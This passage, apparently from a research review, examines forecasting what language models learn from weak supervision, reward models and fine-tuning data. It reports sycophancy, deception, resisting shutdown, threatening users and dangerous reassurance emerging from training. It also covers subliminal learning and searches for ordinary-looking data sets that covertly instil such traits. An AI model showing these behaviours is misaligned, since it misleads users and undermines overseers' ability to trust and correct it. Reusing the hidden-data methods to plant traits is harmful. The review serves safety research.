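|---|---|---|
| New labels from the strong model | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Weak labels passed through an intermediate model | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak labels mixed with the strong model's own answers | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Models fine-tuned directly on the weak answers also gave considerably worse content than before training. The students learned both the persona and the low accuracy. This result is less hopeful than those on the language benchmarks, where students usually outperformed their supervisors. The difference may be partly because a full written answer shows more of a supervisor's habits than a yes-or-no label does.

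Somerstep and colleagues argue that a student should have to beat both its supervisor and the untrained strong model. This seems right for a developer who already has a capable model. A PGR can be positive even when training has made the model worse. For example, if the supervisor scores 50%, the untrained strong model 75% and the ceiling 80%, a student that drops to 65% has a PGR of 0.5.

### Predicting the result from representations

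Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came closer to a forecast. They asked which of the supervisor's mistakes a student will copy, given the representations of both models. In a simplified setting, where each model learns a linear function of fixed activations, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's is approximately

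‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n,

where y lists the n correct labels. P_w keeps the part of the labels that the weak model's main features can express, so (I − P_w)y is the part that the weak model gets wrong. P_s then keeps whatever the strong model's main features can express. The student copies a mistake if it falls among the patterns that the student itself can learn well, and the rest does little harm on new data.

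In one example, the supervisor has an average squared error of 0.4. The student reproduces the supervisor's labels almost perfectly on the training data, but its error on new data is only 0.16. A forecaster who watched the student fit the mistaken labels would have been too pessimistic about its performance on new data.

The formula still contains the correct labels. To remove them, Xue and colleagues used the largest value that any labels of the same overall size could produce. This leaves a score, ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, that depends only on the activations of the two models. They tested whether it tracked the student's error as they changed the supervisor:

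| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What the training changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | 3 on molecular properties | The final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | 2 on ethics | The final layer |
| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | The whole model |

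The score correlated strongly with the student's error in all three tests. It also predicted error among the smaller language models, where the supervisor's size was a poor predictor. The last test is the most demanding because it involves training the whole model, which the theory doesn't cover. In that test, the researchers tried different settings for the score on each data set and reported the best result. Choosing the best settings depends on the students' errors, which a forecaster wouldn't know. Even with the worst settings, the correlation stayed around 0.6, so the score is still moderately useful.

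A correlation of 0.6 would help a developer choose among 28 supervisors, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular student will follow the truth. Xue and colleagues also kept the student and the task fixed in each test, so the results don't show whether the score could have predicted that reward modelling would go worse than language tasks. Computing the score also requires the supervisor's activations. Developers can't record these from human raters, so they would have to find a model that makes the same mistakes as the raters.

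### What the training data can add

Another predictor is based on the data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied tasks in which a proxy fits most examples. For instance, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, but a minority of pictures break the pattern. The paper compared the share of such exceptions in the supervisor's training data with the share in the data the supervisor labels for the student.

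In the paper's simplified model, the student always beats the supervisor if exceptions make up the same share of the supervisor's data and the student's, and there are enough labels. The gain tends to shrink as the squared difference between the two shares grows. If exceptions make up 5% of the supervisor's data and 10% of the student's, the squared difference is 0.0025. If the student's share is 50% instead, it is 0.2025, or 81 times as large. Experiments on image benchmarks with several pairs of models supported the theory.

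This complicates the advice to add counterexamples. If a developer adds them only to the student's data, the supervisor will be labeling cases it has rarely seen, and the student may outperform it by less than before. The developer would do better to improve the supervisor's training or get those labels from a more reliable source. Liu and colleagues also found that when the share of counterexamples differed widely between the two models' data, it helped to retrain the student on the examples it was most confident about. This didn't require anyone to mark the counterexamples.

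### How far can a forecast go without correct labels?

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a limit on all predictors of this kind. They consider students that learn a linear function, and construct two worlds in which a developer sees the same inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students, but the correct answers differ. The average squared errors for one of the supervisors follow from their definitions.

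| | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Does the student improve on the supervisor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | No |
| World 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 | Yes |

Since the developer can't tell the worlds apart, any method that uses only unlabelled data will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. This is consistent with the correlations that Xue and colleagues found, because a label-free score can work well on familiar tasks if the correct answers there usually relate to the models' features in a similar way. But unlabelled data can't confirm that a new task is like the old ones, and truthfulness on questions that raters get wrong could easily be an exception.

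In practice, the proof means that a developer may need few correct labels to tell whether a student will improve on its supervisor. The number depends on how large the student's gain or loss is and how many different supervisors the developer wants to compare, but not on the size of the student's representation. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 correct labels were enough to judge this reliably when all the comparisons depended on the same missing fact. When the comparisons were independent, the number rose from 175 for two comparisons to 749 for 256.

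The data are artificial and the students are linear, so the numbers won't carry over directly to language models. Even so, a few hundred carefully checked answers would cost little compared with a large training run, though they would need to include questions that the raters get wrong.

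## What do reward models learn from feedback?

Developers train the language model on the reward model's scores, so the language model can pick up a proxy that the reward model has learned. Reward modelling also gave the weakest results in the weak-to-strong experiments of 2023. A large study from the same year tested reward models on material unlike their training data to see what they had learned.

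### Sixty-nine changes of material

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied whether a reward model trained on answers people can check would still pick the better answer when people can't check. Nobody could grade such a test, so they built 69 substitute tests, called distribution shifts. In each, they trained a reward model on one kind of material and tested it on another, with known correct answers for both. The intended concept was following instructions, though some tests concern truth.

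They built their main reward model from LLaMA-30B, a language model released in early 2023. They replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one and fine-tuned the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

Some of the shifts are extreme but don't target a particular proxy, such as those from Python problems to US history, from easy puzzles to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. The others, called probing shifts, use test examples on which a specific proxy fails. For example, the better answer might always be the shorter one in the training data and the longer one in the test.

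A low score can mean that the model learned the wrong rule or that the test was too hard for it. To tell these apart, Clymer and colleagues defined

elicitation = (accuracy after training on other material) / (accuracy after training on the test material).

The denominator of elicitation estimates what the model is capable of. The reward model trained on Python problems was right on 84% of the history questions, which gave an elicitation of 87%. Some test sets contained giveaway cues, such as the prompts used to provoke sycophancy, so the researchers estimated capability on cleaned versions of those sets. Since every test offers two answers, guessing gives an elicitation of about 50%.

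The reward models did well on most of the extreme shifts. Training on ordinary Python gave 96% elicitation on problems in an altered version of the language, and training on easy pattern puzzles gave 75% on much harder ones. It would be natural to conclude that the models had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. The probing tests suggest otherwise:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy of picking the likelier text | Capability |
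|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | TruthfulQA | 59% | 41% | 94% |
| Python problems | Science questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| Mathematics | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Requests that contain a user's mistake | 94% | 52% | 97% |

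The fourth column, which is computed without a reward model, shows how often the pretrained model assigned the better answer a higher probability as text.

In a simplified version of the best-known example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks, but not in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Clymer and colleagues report that a reward model trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions preferred blatantly disobedient answers. Their figures give an accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing. This is a serious failure for a model that could have reached 92%, but it looks more like the absence of a useful rule than a learned preference for rewards. The same training gave about 64% accuracy on TruthfulQA.

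Clymer and colleagues found that replacing about six of the 650 training examples (about 1%) with counterexamples from the test material completely changed the outcome on most of the shifts they tried, including one on sycophancy. But a model trained on data that favoured short answers kept preferring them even when 10% of the examples favoured long ones. It reached almost zero training loss, and they suggest that it may have memorized the exceptions instead of giving up the rule. In grammar experiments by Lovering and colleagues, the number of counterexamples needed also depended heavily on the proxy.

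### Does a preference for likely text explain the mistakes?

Across the 69 shifts, a reward model's accuracy on the new material correlated at 0.7 with the accuracy of always picking the more likely text, and below 0.07 with capability. Capability was close to 100% on most tests, which limited how much it could correlate with anything, but also means that a lack of ability explains few of the failures. The reward model chose the more likely text on 70% of the test examples and the correct answer on only 66%.

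This is odd, because nothing built into a reward model makes it score likely text higher. A language model produces likely text by design, but here the last layer started out random, and swapping the labels "good" and "bad" in the training data would have reversed the reward model's rankings.

A simple explanation is that likely text was a proxy, or spurious cue, in the training data, but the evidence that the reward models picked it up is weak. Wrong answers tend to be harder to predict because there are many ways to get an answer wrong and few to get it right. The likelier text was the better answer in 78% of the training examples for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones. If the reward models had picked up this cue, they should have made more of the same mistakes as the likelier-text rule when the rule fitted their training data better. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak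 relationship (0.2) between the two.

They also trained models on data in which the likelier text was usually the worse answer. The spurious-cue explanation predicts that these models would learn to prefer unlikely text, making the correlation negative, but the correlation disappeared instead. The result is inconclusive because many of the new training sets were narrow, and models could fit them by recognizing a few repeated words.

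The researchers then suggested that features common in pretraining data are more salient to the reward model. On this view, the model learned to detect something like a helpful or agreeable persona, rather than likely text as such, because pretraining had contained so many examples of that persona. The researchers called their evidence for this weak, and I think they were right. The idea gained support mainly because its rival predicted the data badly.

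The correlation of 0.7 is still useful to a forecaster, whatever explains it. The likelier-text score accounts for about half the variation in accuracy between tests, and anyone can compute it before training a reward model. On TruthfulQA, for example, the true answer was the likelier one in only 41% of pairs, which would have been a warning. But computing the score requires test questions with known correct answers, and a low score doesn't show which proxy the model will learn.

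### Can a small model forecast a larger one?

If small and large reward models fail on the same tests, a developer could train a cheap small one first and use its results as a forecast. Clymer and colleagues compared the accuracy of three smaller models with that of LLaMA-30B across all 69 shifts:

| Smaller model | Correlation with LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.90 |
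| LLaMA-13B | 0.95 |

The correlations are high, but the largest model is only about ten times the size of the smallest, and the correlation is already lower between models that far apart in size. The correlations also include tests that were easy for every model and tests that were hard for every model, so they may be less informative about cases where a model is about equally likely to learn either of two rules.

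Relying on the small model alone would mislead a forecaster about some results, because they changed with model size. Accuracy rose with size on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the probing shifts. Larger reward models also shared more of their mistakes with a rule that picks the likelier text. A pilot run on a small model could therefore understate how closely a larger model will follow what is common in pretraining text.

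The forecast also depends on how the developers train. Clymer and colleagues compared seven training methods on GENIES, a benchmark of 15 of the hardest shifts. They scored each method by how much it improved on a baseline that picks the likelier text, relative to the model's capability. Mass mean shift scored highest at 12%, compared with 4% for standard fine-tuning, −1% for random guessing, and a maximum possible score of about 48%. It takes the average difference between the model's activations on good and bad responses, and prefers whichever new response lies further in that direction. The comparison is somewhat unfair to standard fine-tuning, because the researchers chose these shifts partly because it did poorly on them. Even so, mass mean shift did about as badly as guessing, or worse, on six of the 15.

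### What the ratings reward

GENIES used clear-cut pairs of good and bad responses, but in real preference data, the ratings themselves partly reward the proxy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* used a regression to show that agreement with the user was one of the best predictors of raters' choices. The paper also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. That reward model had learned partly from the same data.

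The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored an answer that convincingly agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

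The 95% figure overstates how much the reward model favors agreement. The corrections in that comparison gave no details, while a similar reward model had rated each agreeing answer the best of 4,096 attempts. Length and polish could account for much of the difference. The 45% figure is more worrying because it comes from a fairer comparison, in which both answers gave reasons.

When the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, the same reward model selected more truthful ones, so it could judge truth better than these results suggest. As with the lie detectors tested by von Klinski and colleagues, the model had information about truth that it didn't fully use by default.

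Grades from a language model can also teach inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found only a modest preference for agreement in human data, wrote grading instructions that either emphasized or played down a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on a language model's grades. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with instructions that emphasized a value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with instructions that played it down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. The average effect of a well-meant instruction is therefore probably smaller.

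### Reading features from preference data before training

The sycophancy study began with a list of features to look for. A forecaster would also like to find proxies that nobody has thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to do this in three steps:

1. Convert both responses in each pair to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. Train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network learns 32 features and describes each pair with about four of them.
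2. Show a language model some pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe the difference in words. Discard descriptions that fail to match the feature on other pairs.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the raters' choices from the features, while holding length constant.

A short list of readable features predicted the choices with an average AUROC of 0.672 across seven data sets, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. On average, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so they account for most of what a reward model can learn from these data.

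Some of the results amount to warnings about particular proxies. The table shows how much a feature changed a response's chance of winning.

| Data set | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
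| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

Raters probably disliked the uncertain answers because they were unhelpful, but a reward model could learn to penalize all uncertainty. Earlier research found that training on Anthropic's comparisons makes models overconfident. Most annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so the penalty for sustainability seems to come from responses that raised the subject where it was irrelevant, rather than from the annotators' politics.

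Movva and colleagues tested the refusal feature by changing training labels. In the LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, raters had often chosen a harmful answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original labels was right on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. Reversing the labels of 1,000 of these pairs raised accuracy to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. This is good causal evidence that the feature shaped what the reward model learned. Others had already reported that LMArena data made models less safe, so the result was not a blind forecast.

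Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences that raters express from those a data set can measure. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, a developer can't tell from the ratings whether raters like formality. Likewise, a developer can't tell whether raters prefer true answers or answers that agree with the user unless the data set includes pairs in which only the true answer contradicts the user. The developer can check for such pairs before paying for any ratings.

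However, this method would have trouble finding them. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. The method can indicate that raters reward confidence or flattery, but measuring how much they reward truth would require checking the answers separately.

### When the model exaggerates the data

A forecaster can't tell how heavily a reward model will rely on a feature just from knowing that the feature predicts the ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with reward models' preferences for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People and reward models then chose between the versions, with people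 judging 100 pairs for each feature.

On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features in these pairs (having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with their preferences), while a reward model favored them (+0.36). Across all five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

The researchers then examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of two responses was formatted as a list, raters had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Yet the reward models' choices differed from people's on over half of the jargon pairs and only about 15% of the list pairs, so the feature with the smaller imbalance in the training data had the larger error. One reason is that people also liked lists in the new test, so models that strongly favored lists usually matched people's choices.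 Another may be that jargon is easy for a model to detect, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't measure this.

Adding counterexamples in which the losing response had more of the unwanted feature reduced disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen the sycophantic version less often than people did, so the extra examples pushed them further from human preferences. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the developer's goal, since a developer who wants truthfulness might accept a reward model that penalizes flattery more than people do.

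### The same ratings on different base models

The correlation with likelier text suggested that a reward model's preferences come partly from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by having ten reward models score words from their vocabularies as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Five of the top ten answers from reward models built on Google's Gemma concerned relationships, such as "Love", and none concerned individual achievement. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words such as "Freedom" and "Opportunity".

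The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained models assigned to these words before any preference training. To rule out differences in the feedback as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early on and then stabilized about a third of the way through training. With other data, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after the same number of comparisons.

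This supports the idea behind Clymer and colleagues' salience hypothesis, with newer models and a controlled comparison. In both studies, the pretrained model's own probabilities indicated what the reward model would favour. The experiment provides less evidence about truthfulness. "Love" and "Freedom" are both acceptable answers, and the preference data probably contained little about either, so the ratings did little to constrain the base model's leanings. Raters tend to favour true answers, which may overcome such leanings faster. But on questions where truth and agreement earn the same ratings, the feedback constrains those leanings just as little.

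A forecaster therefore can't rely on the preference data alone and has to consider the base model as well.

### How much of the bias reaches the language model?

A biased reward model doesn't always make the language model more biased. Shapira and colleagues worked out when it does. Suppose users state a false belief, and the language model agrees with it in a share p of its answers. If the last step of training is gentle, the change in that share is approximately

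β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. With β at 0.1 and agreement worth one extra point, a model that agrees half the time will do so about 2.5 percentage points more often after training. A model that agrees only 2% of the time will change by about 0.2 points. Confidence before training therefore protects a model, because it rarely produces the answers that the reward model would reinforce.

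Under stronger training pressure, the behavior with the lower average reward can become more common. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% are charming enough to score 10. Agreement then earns only 0.1 on average, so gentle training makes it less common. The exact formula weights each answer by e^(β × reward), where a larger β means stronger pressure. At β = 1, a correction has a weight of 2.7 and agreeing answers have an average weight of about 221, so training makes agreement more common.

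The Claude 2 results also varied with the method of optimization. Some kinds of sycophancy became less common when the researchers drew up to 32 answers from a language model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, but some became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. In a harder test, the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to choose among 4,096 answers. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truth chose.

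A developer can estimate the terms in Shapira and colleagues' formula after training the reward model but before using it. The developer samples the language model's answers to questions that contain a false belief, sorts them into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it, and compares the two groups' scores. In the researchers' experiments, agreement often earned the higher reward, and this gap predicted which way the language model's behaviour changed. The highest-scoring answers are worth examining separately, because a few hundred samples could easily miss the rare ones that matter most under strong optimization.

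## How well can the effects of training be forecast from the data today?

Shapira and colleagues' formula needs a finished reward model, but developers often want a warning before they train anything. A data set can have effects that nobody expected from reading it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a data set of business skills that turned out, after deployment, to have made Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Since 2025, researchers have tried to predict such effects by recording a model's activations on the data, or by having a language model read the data as text.

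### A direction for each trait

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a forecast based on directions in a model's activations. A persona vector is the direction that goes with a character trait, such as sycophancy. An automated pipeline builds it from a short description of the trait:

1. Write prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it.
2. Record the model's activations while it answers both kinds of prompt.
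3. Average the activations for answers that show the trait, and do the same for answers that don't.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

The researchers checked the result by steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activations while it writes. Adding the sycophancy vector made the model flatter users, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent facts. This is better evidence than a successful probe, because it shows the vector can change what the model does.

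To forecast the effect of a data set, they used the projection difference. It measures how much further along the vector the training answers lie than the answers the model would have given to the same prompts:

projection difference = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)] · v / ‖v‖

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the training answer, ŷᵢ is the model's own answer, a is the average activation over an answer, and v is the persona vector. If the training answers average 5.0 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 3.5, the difference is 1.5. Subtracting the model's own average matters because some prompts tend to produce flattery in any model. A data set of replies to nervous poets might average high along the sycophancy direction, but training on it should change the model little if the model would have written similar replies without the training.

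Anthropic tested this on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using data sets designed to produce sycophancy, hallucination or "evil". Some of the data sets did so indirectly. For example, training on wrong answers to school maths problems raised all three traits. The projection difference, computed before training, predicted well which data sets would raise which trait.

These data sets were built to differ, which probably made them easier to rank. A second test used real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection. The researchers fine-tuned separate models on the samples with the highest projection difference, the lowest, and a random selection. The high samples raised the trait compared with the random ones, and the low samples usually lowered it. These effects held even after a language model had removed every sample that openly showed the trait. Some of the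 remaining samples that promoted a trait were hard to spot by eye. For example, requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning can act much like steering, which would explain why activations recorded before training can help predict the model's behavior afterwards. If the easiest way to fit the data is to add roughly the same vector to the activations on every input, and that vector points along an existing persona direction, the model moves along that direction on all inputs. The prediction also requires the direction to keep representing the same trait during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that it does, at least for four traits in one 7-billion-parameter model, where vectors taken from early pretraining checkpoints could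 still steer the finished chat model.

### Injecting the data into the model

A persona vector can only warn about the trait it was built for. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, take the direction from the training data instead:

1. Run the untrained model on each training example and record its activations at the last token, in every layer.
2. Average them over the n examples to get one vector per layer, h = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ.
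3. Ask the model test questions while adding k × h to its activations, where k sets the strength.
4. Count how often the behavior appears. This rate is the forecast.

Some of the test data came from models told to love pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. These models wrote number lists and short answers, and people and language models filtered out anything that hinted at the subject. A model trained on the remaining data still picks up the preference, an effect called subliminal learning. GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the filtered data, even after the researchers told it that preferences can spread this way.

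The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The first four rows give the share of answers that name the favorite, and the remaining rows give the share of attack prompts that got an unsafe answer.

| Training data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a panda lover | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Written by a UK lover | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Written by a Reagan lover | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
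| Written by a New York lover | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Harmless instructions on safety topics | 40.75% | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions on other topics | 40.75% | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The forecast gets the direction right in seven of the eight rows, but its size is unreliable, and it missed the Reagan result by 76 points. In the New York row, neutral data also lowered the preference, to 0.8%, slightly below where the slanted data left it. Fine-tuning of any kind therefore seems to make the model rarely choose New York, and the method could not predict this general effect. The safety forecasts also rank the data sets badly, since they put both sets of instructions above both sets of code, and training produced the opposite order.

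I would somewhat discount even the seven forecasts that got the direction right. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and kept the strongest effect that left the model coherent, which favors forecasts of a rise. For the instructions on safety topics, subtracting the vector raised the unsafe rate to 48%, slightly more than adding it did. If the vector captured only what the model would learn from the data, subtracting it should have lowered the rate. Some of the predicted rise may therefore come simply from disturbing the model. This doesn't seem to explain the results for instructions on other topics, where subtracting the vector at the same strength left the rate almost unchanged.

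The method takes little compute. The panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 seconds to train the model. Four training examples were enough to predict a rise in the preference for Reagan, but every example in that dataset was slanted, and a mixture of slanted and ordinary examples would probably need more.

### Asking a model to read the data

Methods based on activations need access to the model's internals and don't give a probability. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark for forecasters that do give a probability. It has over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy, deception and concealing uncertainty. Each question is whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain data set will increase a certain failure mode.

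Ten of the data sets each show one failure in one field. In the sycophancy set, for example, an assistant giving business advice praises plans with obvious flaws. Another six contain verified answers to factual questions. The other 16 are samples of ordinary training data, most with bad examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, sampling 20 answers to each. Each question had four options, one of them misaligned. They counted a failure mode as having emerged if the model chose the misaligned option more often than before training, and the increase was both statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning. The comparison with drift matters because, with so many answers, a shift of half a percentage point can be statistically significant.

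They held out the five most capable models and nine of the data sets for the final test, so a forecaster had to predict how a stronger model would respond to new data, as a developer would have to. The failure mode occurred in 95 of the 426 test cases.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, forecasting its own training | 0.448 |
| Frontier models asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
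| Frontier models shown how weaker models responded to the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals described below | 0.785 |
| The decomposed forecaster | 0.801 |

When asked directly for forecasts, frontier models did little better than guessing, and some did worse. The target models did worse than chance at forecasting the effects of their own training. They may have no special insight into it, or they may be worse at forecasting in general, since they were weaker than the other forecasters. Results from weaker models improved forecasts a good deal, much as results from small reward models had helped predict those of larger ones, but getting these results requires training the weaker models on the new data first.

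The decomposed forecaster does without this. One language model, the auditor, samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 training examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. A second model reads the report and scores how coherently the data push towards each failure mode. A logistic regression then combines four signals:

- **Base rate (R):** how often this failure mode emerged in earlier training runs.
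- **Coherence (C):** how deliberately and consistently the data push towards this failure mode.
- **Breadth (B):** the highest coherence score the data set received for any failure mode.
- **Starting rate (S):** how often the target model chose the misaligned option before training.

The forecast is

p = σ(−1.97 + 0.96R + 2.40B − 0.50C − 0.19S),

with each signal measured in standard deviations from its average. When all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. If breadth and coherence are both one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48%, and if the failure mode is also unusually common, to 71%. The negative weight on coherence looks odd, but breadth and coherence are almost the same number (their correlation is 0.97), so the regression uses one to correct the other. Removing either one leaves the results about as good.

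On a version of the test with equal numbers of cases that emerged and cases that didn't, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. On the original test, where 22% of the cases emerged, its Brier score was 0.134. Predicting 22% for every case would score 0.173, so the forecaster removes a bit less than a quarter of that error. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the forecaster when it had the same signals, but its Brier score was 0.206, so a developer would have done better to use 22% for every case.

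### Which signals carried the forecast

The base rate was the one signal the forecaster couldn't lose. Without it, AUROC fell from 0.797 to 0.655. (These tests used slightly less training data, hence 0.797 and not 0.801.) Without either signal from reading the data, it fell to 0.736. That makes reading look like a minor help, but Chen and colleagues also scored the forecasts within a single failure mode and within a single data set:

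| Signals used | All cases | Within one failure mode | Within one data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Base rate and starting rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| All but coherence | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |

Suppose a developer worries about sycophancy and has to choose between several data sets. The base rate for sycophancy is the same for all of them, so it can't guide the choice, but reading the data helps meaningfully. The "one failure mode" column shows this comparison.

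Once a developer has settled on a data set, reading it doesn't improve the forecast of which failures to expect. The forecaster does well in the last column because some failure modes emerge more often than others whatever the data. This is discouraging for forecasting which concept a model will learn from a given set of feedback, because that question is also about one data set and several possible outcomes. The forecaster can't use a base rate for a new proxy either, because nobody has tested that proxy in earlier training runs.

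The forecaster also uses very little information about the model. For a given data set and failure mode, three of its four signals are identical for every model, and the fourth, the starting rate, has little effect on the forecast. Yet the way particular models responded to particular data accounted for up to 40% of the variation in outcomes (including noise in the labels), compared with 33% for the data set alone. Christian and colleagues' reward models differed after identical training, which is another reason to want a signal that depends on the model. Extractability might be one, but nobody seems to have added it to a forecaster of this kind.

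### Do the forecasts help to clean the data?

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove bad examples. A language model read each example together with the forecast and dropped those that showed the predicted failure. They tested this on UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, after mixing in 10% sycophantic advice. Training on the filtered data added 26% less misalignment in one model and 59% less in another than training on the unfiltered data.

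The results on UltraChat alone are harder to interpret. Filtering removed 244 of 1,000 examples and slightly reduced the added misalignment in all four models tested, but for GPT-4.1, removing 244 examples at random reduced it more. When another model questioned the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to 30 turns, there was no clear difference between those trained on filtered and unfiltered data. UltraChat may contain too little bad material for filtering to matter. The forecaster may also have learned to predict answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not correspond closely to behavior in conversation.

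### Data built to surprise the reader

The bad examples in AlignmentForecastBench are mostly recognizable once someone looks for them. Ye and colleagues made a harder test by searching for data sets that look ordinary and still have a specific unwanted effect. They chose eight effects, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown and behaving like someone from the nineteenth century. Their main search worked like selective breeding:

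1. A language model writes 200 descriptions of possible data sets, half of them on ordinary topics such as personal finance.
2. Another model turns each description into sets of about 150 prompts and answers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each set and measure how often it shows the effect. Other models judge whether the data look ordinary and whether the effect would surprise a reader.
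4. The best descriptions survive, a language model makes small changes to copies of them, and the process repeats for 40 rounds.

This search alone involved fine-tuning on about 190,000 data sets. Ye and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite ordinary answers so that they pushed towards the effect, and borrowed two methods from work on subliminal learning. They then rescored the 9,119 best candidates with stronger models not used in the search, and kept 6,575.

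One of these data sets consists of friendly household advice, such as what to do with leftover chicken or how to replace cumin in taco meat. One answer assures a tired cook that a shortcut will work perfectly. After training on this data set, the small model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home. The model may have learned to reassure people, even when reassurance is dangerous. Ye and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the model learned a proxy for helpfulness that no single training example would reveal.

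How often could a reader name the hidden effect?

| Reader | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.6 models | Pick the effect from a list of eight | All three missed it for 20% of the data sets |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Name up to four likely effects, without a list | Full match for 19.1%, partial for 36.9%, weak for 24.8%, none for 19.2% |
| 21 machine-learning researchers | Pick from the list, for a sample of 64 data sets | Right in 21% of trials |
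| GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort | The same 64 data sets | Right in 57% of trials |

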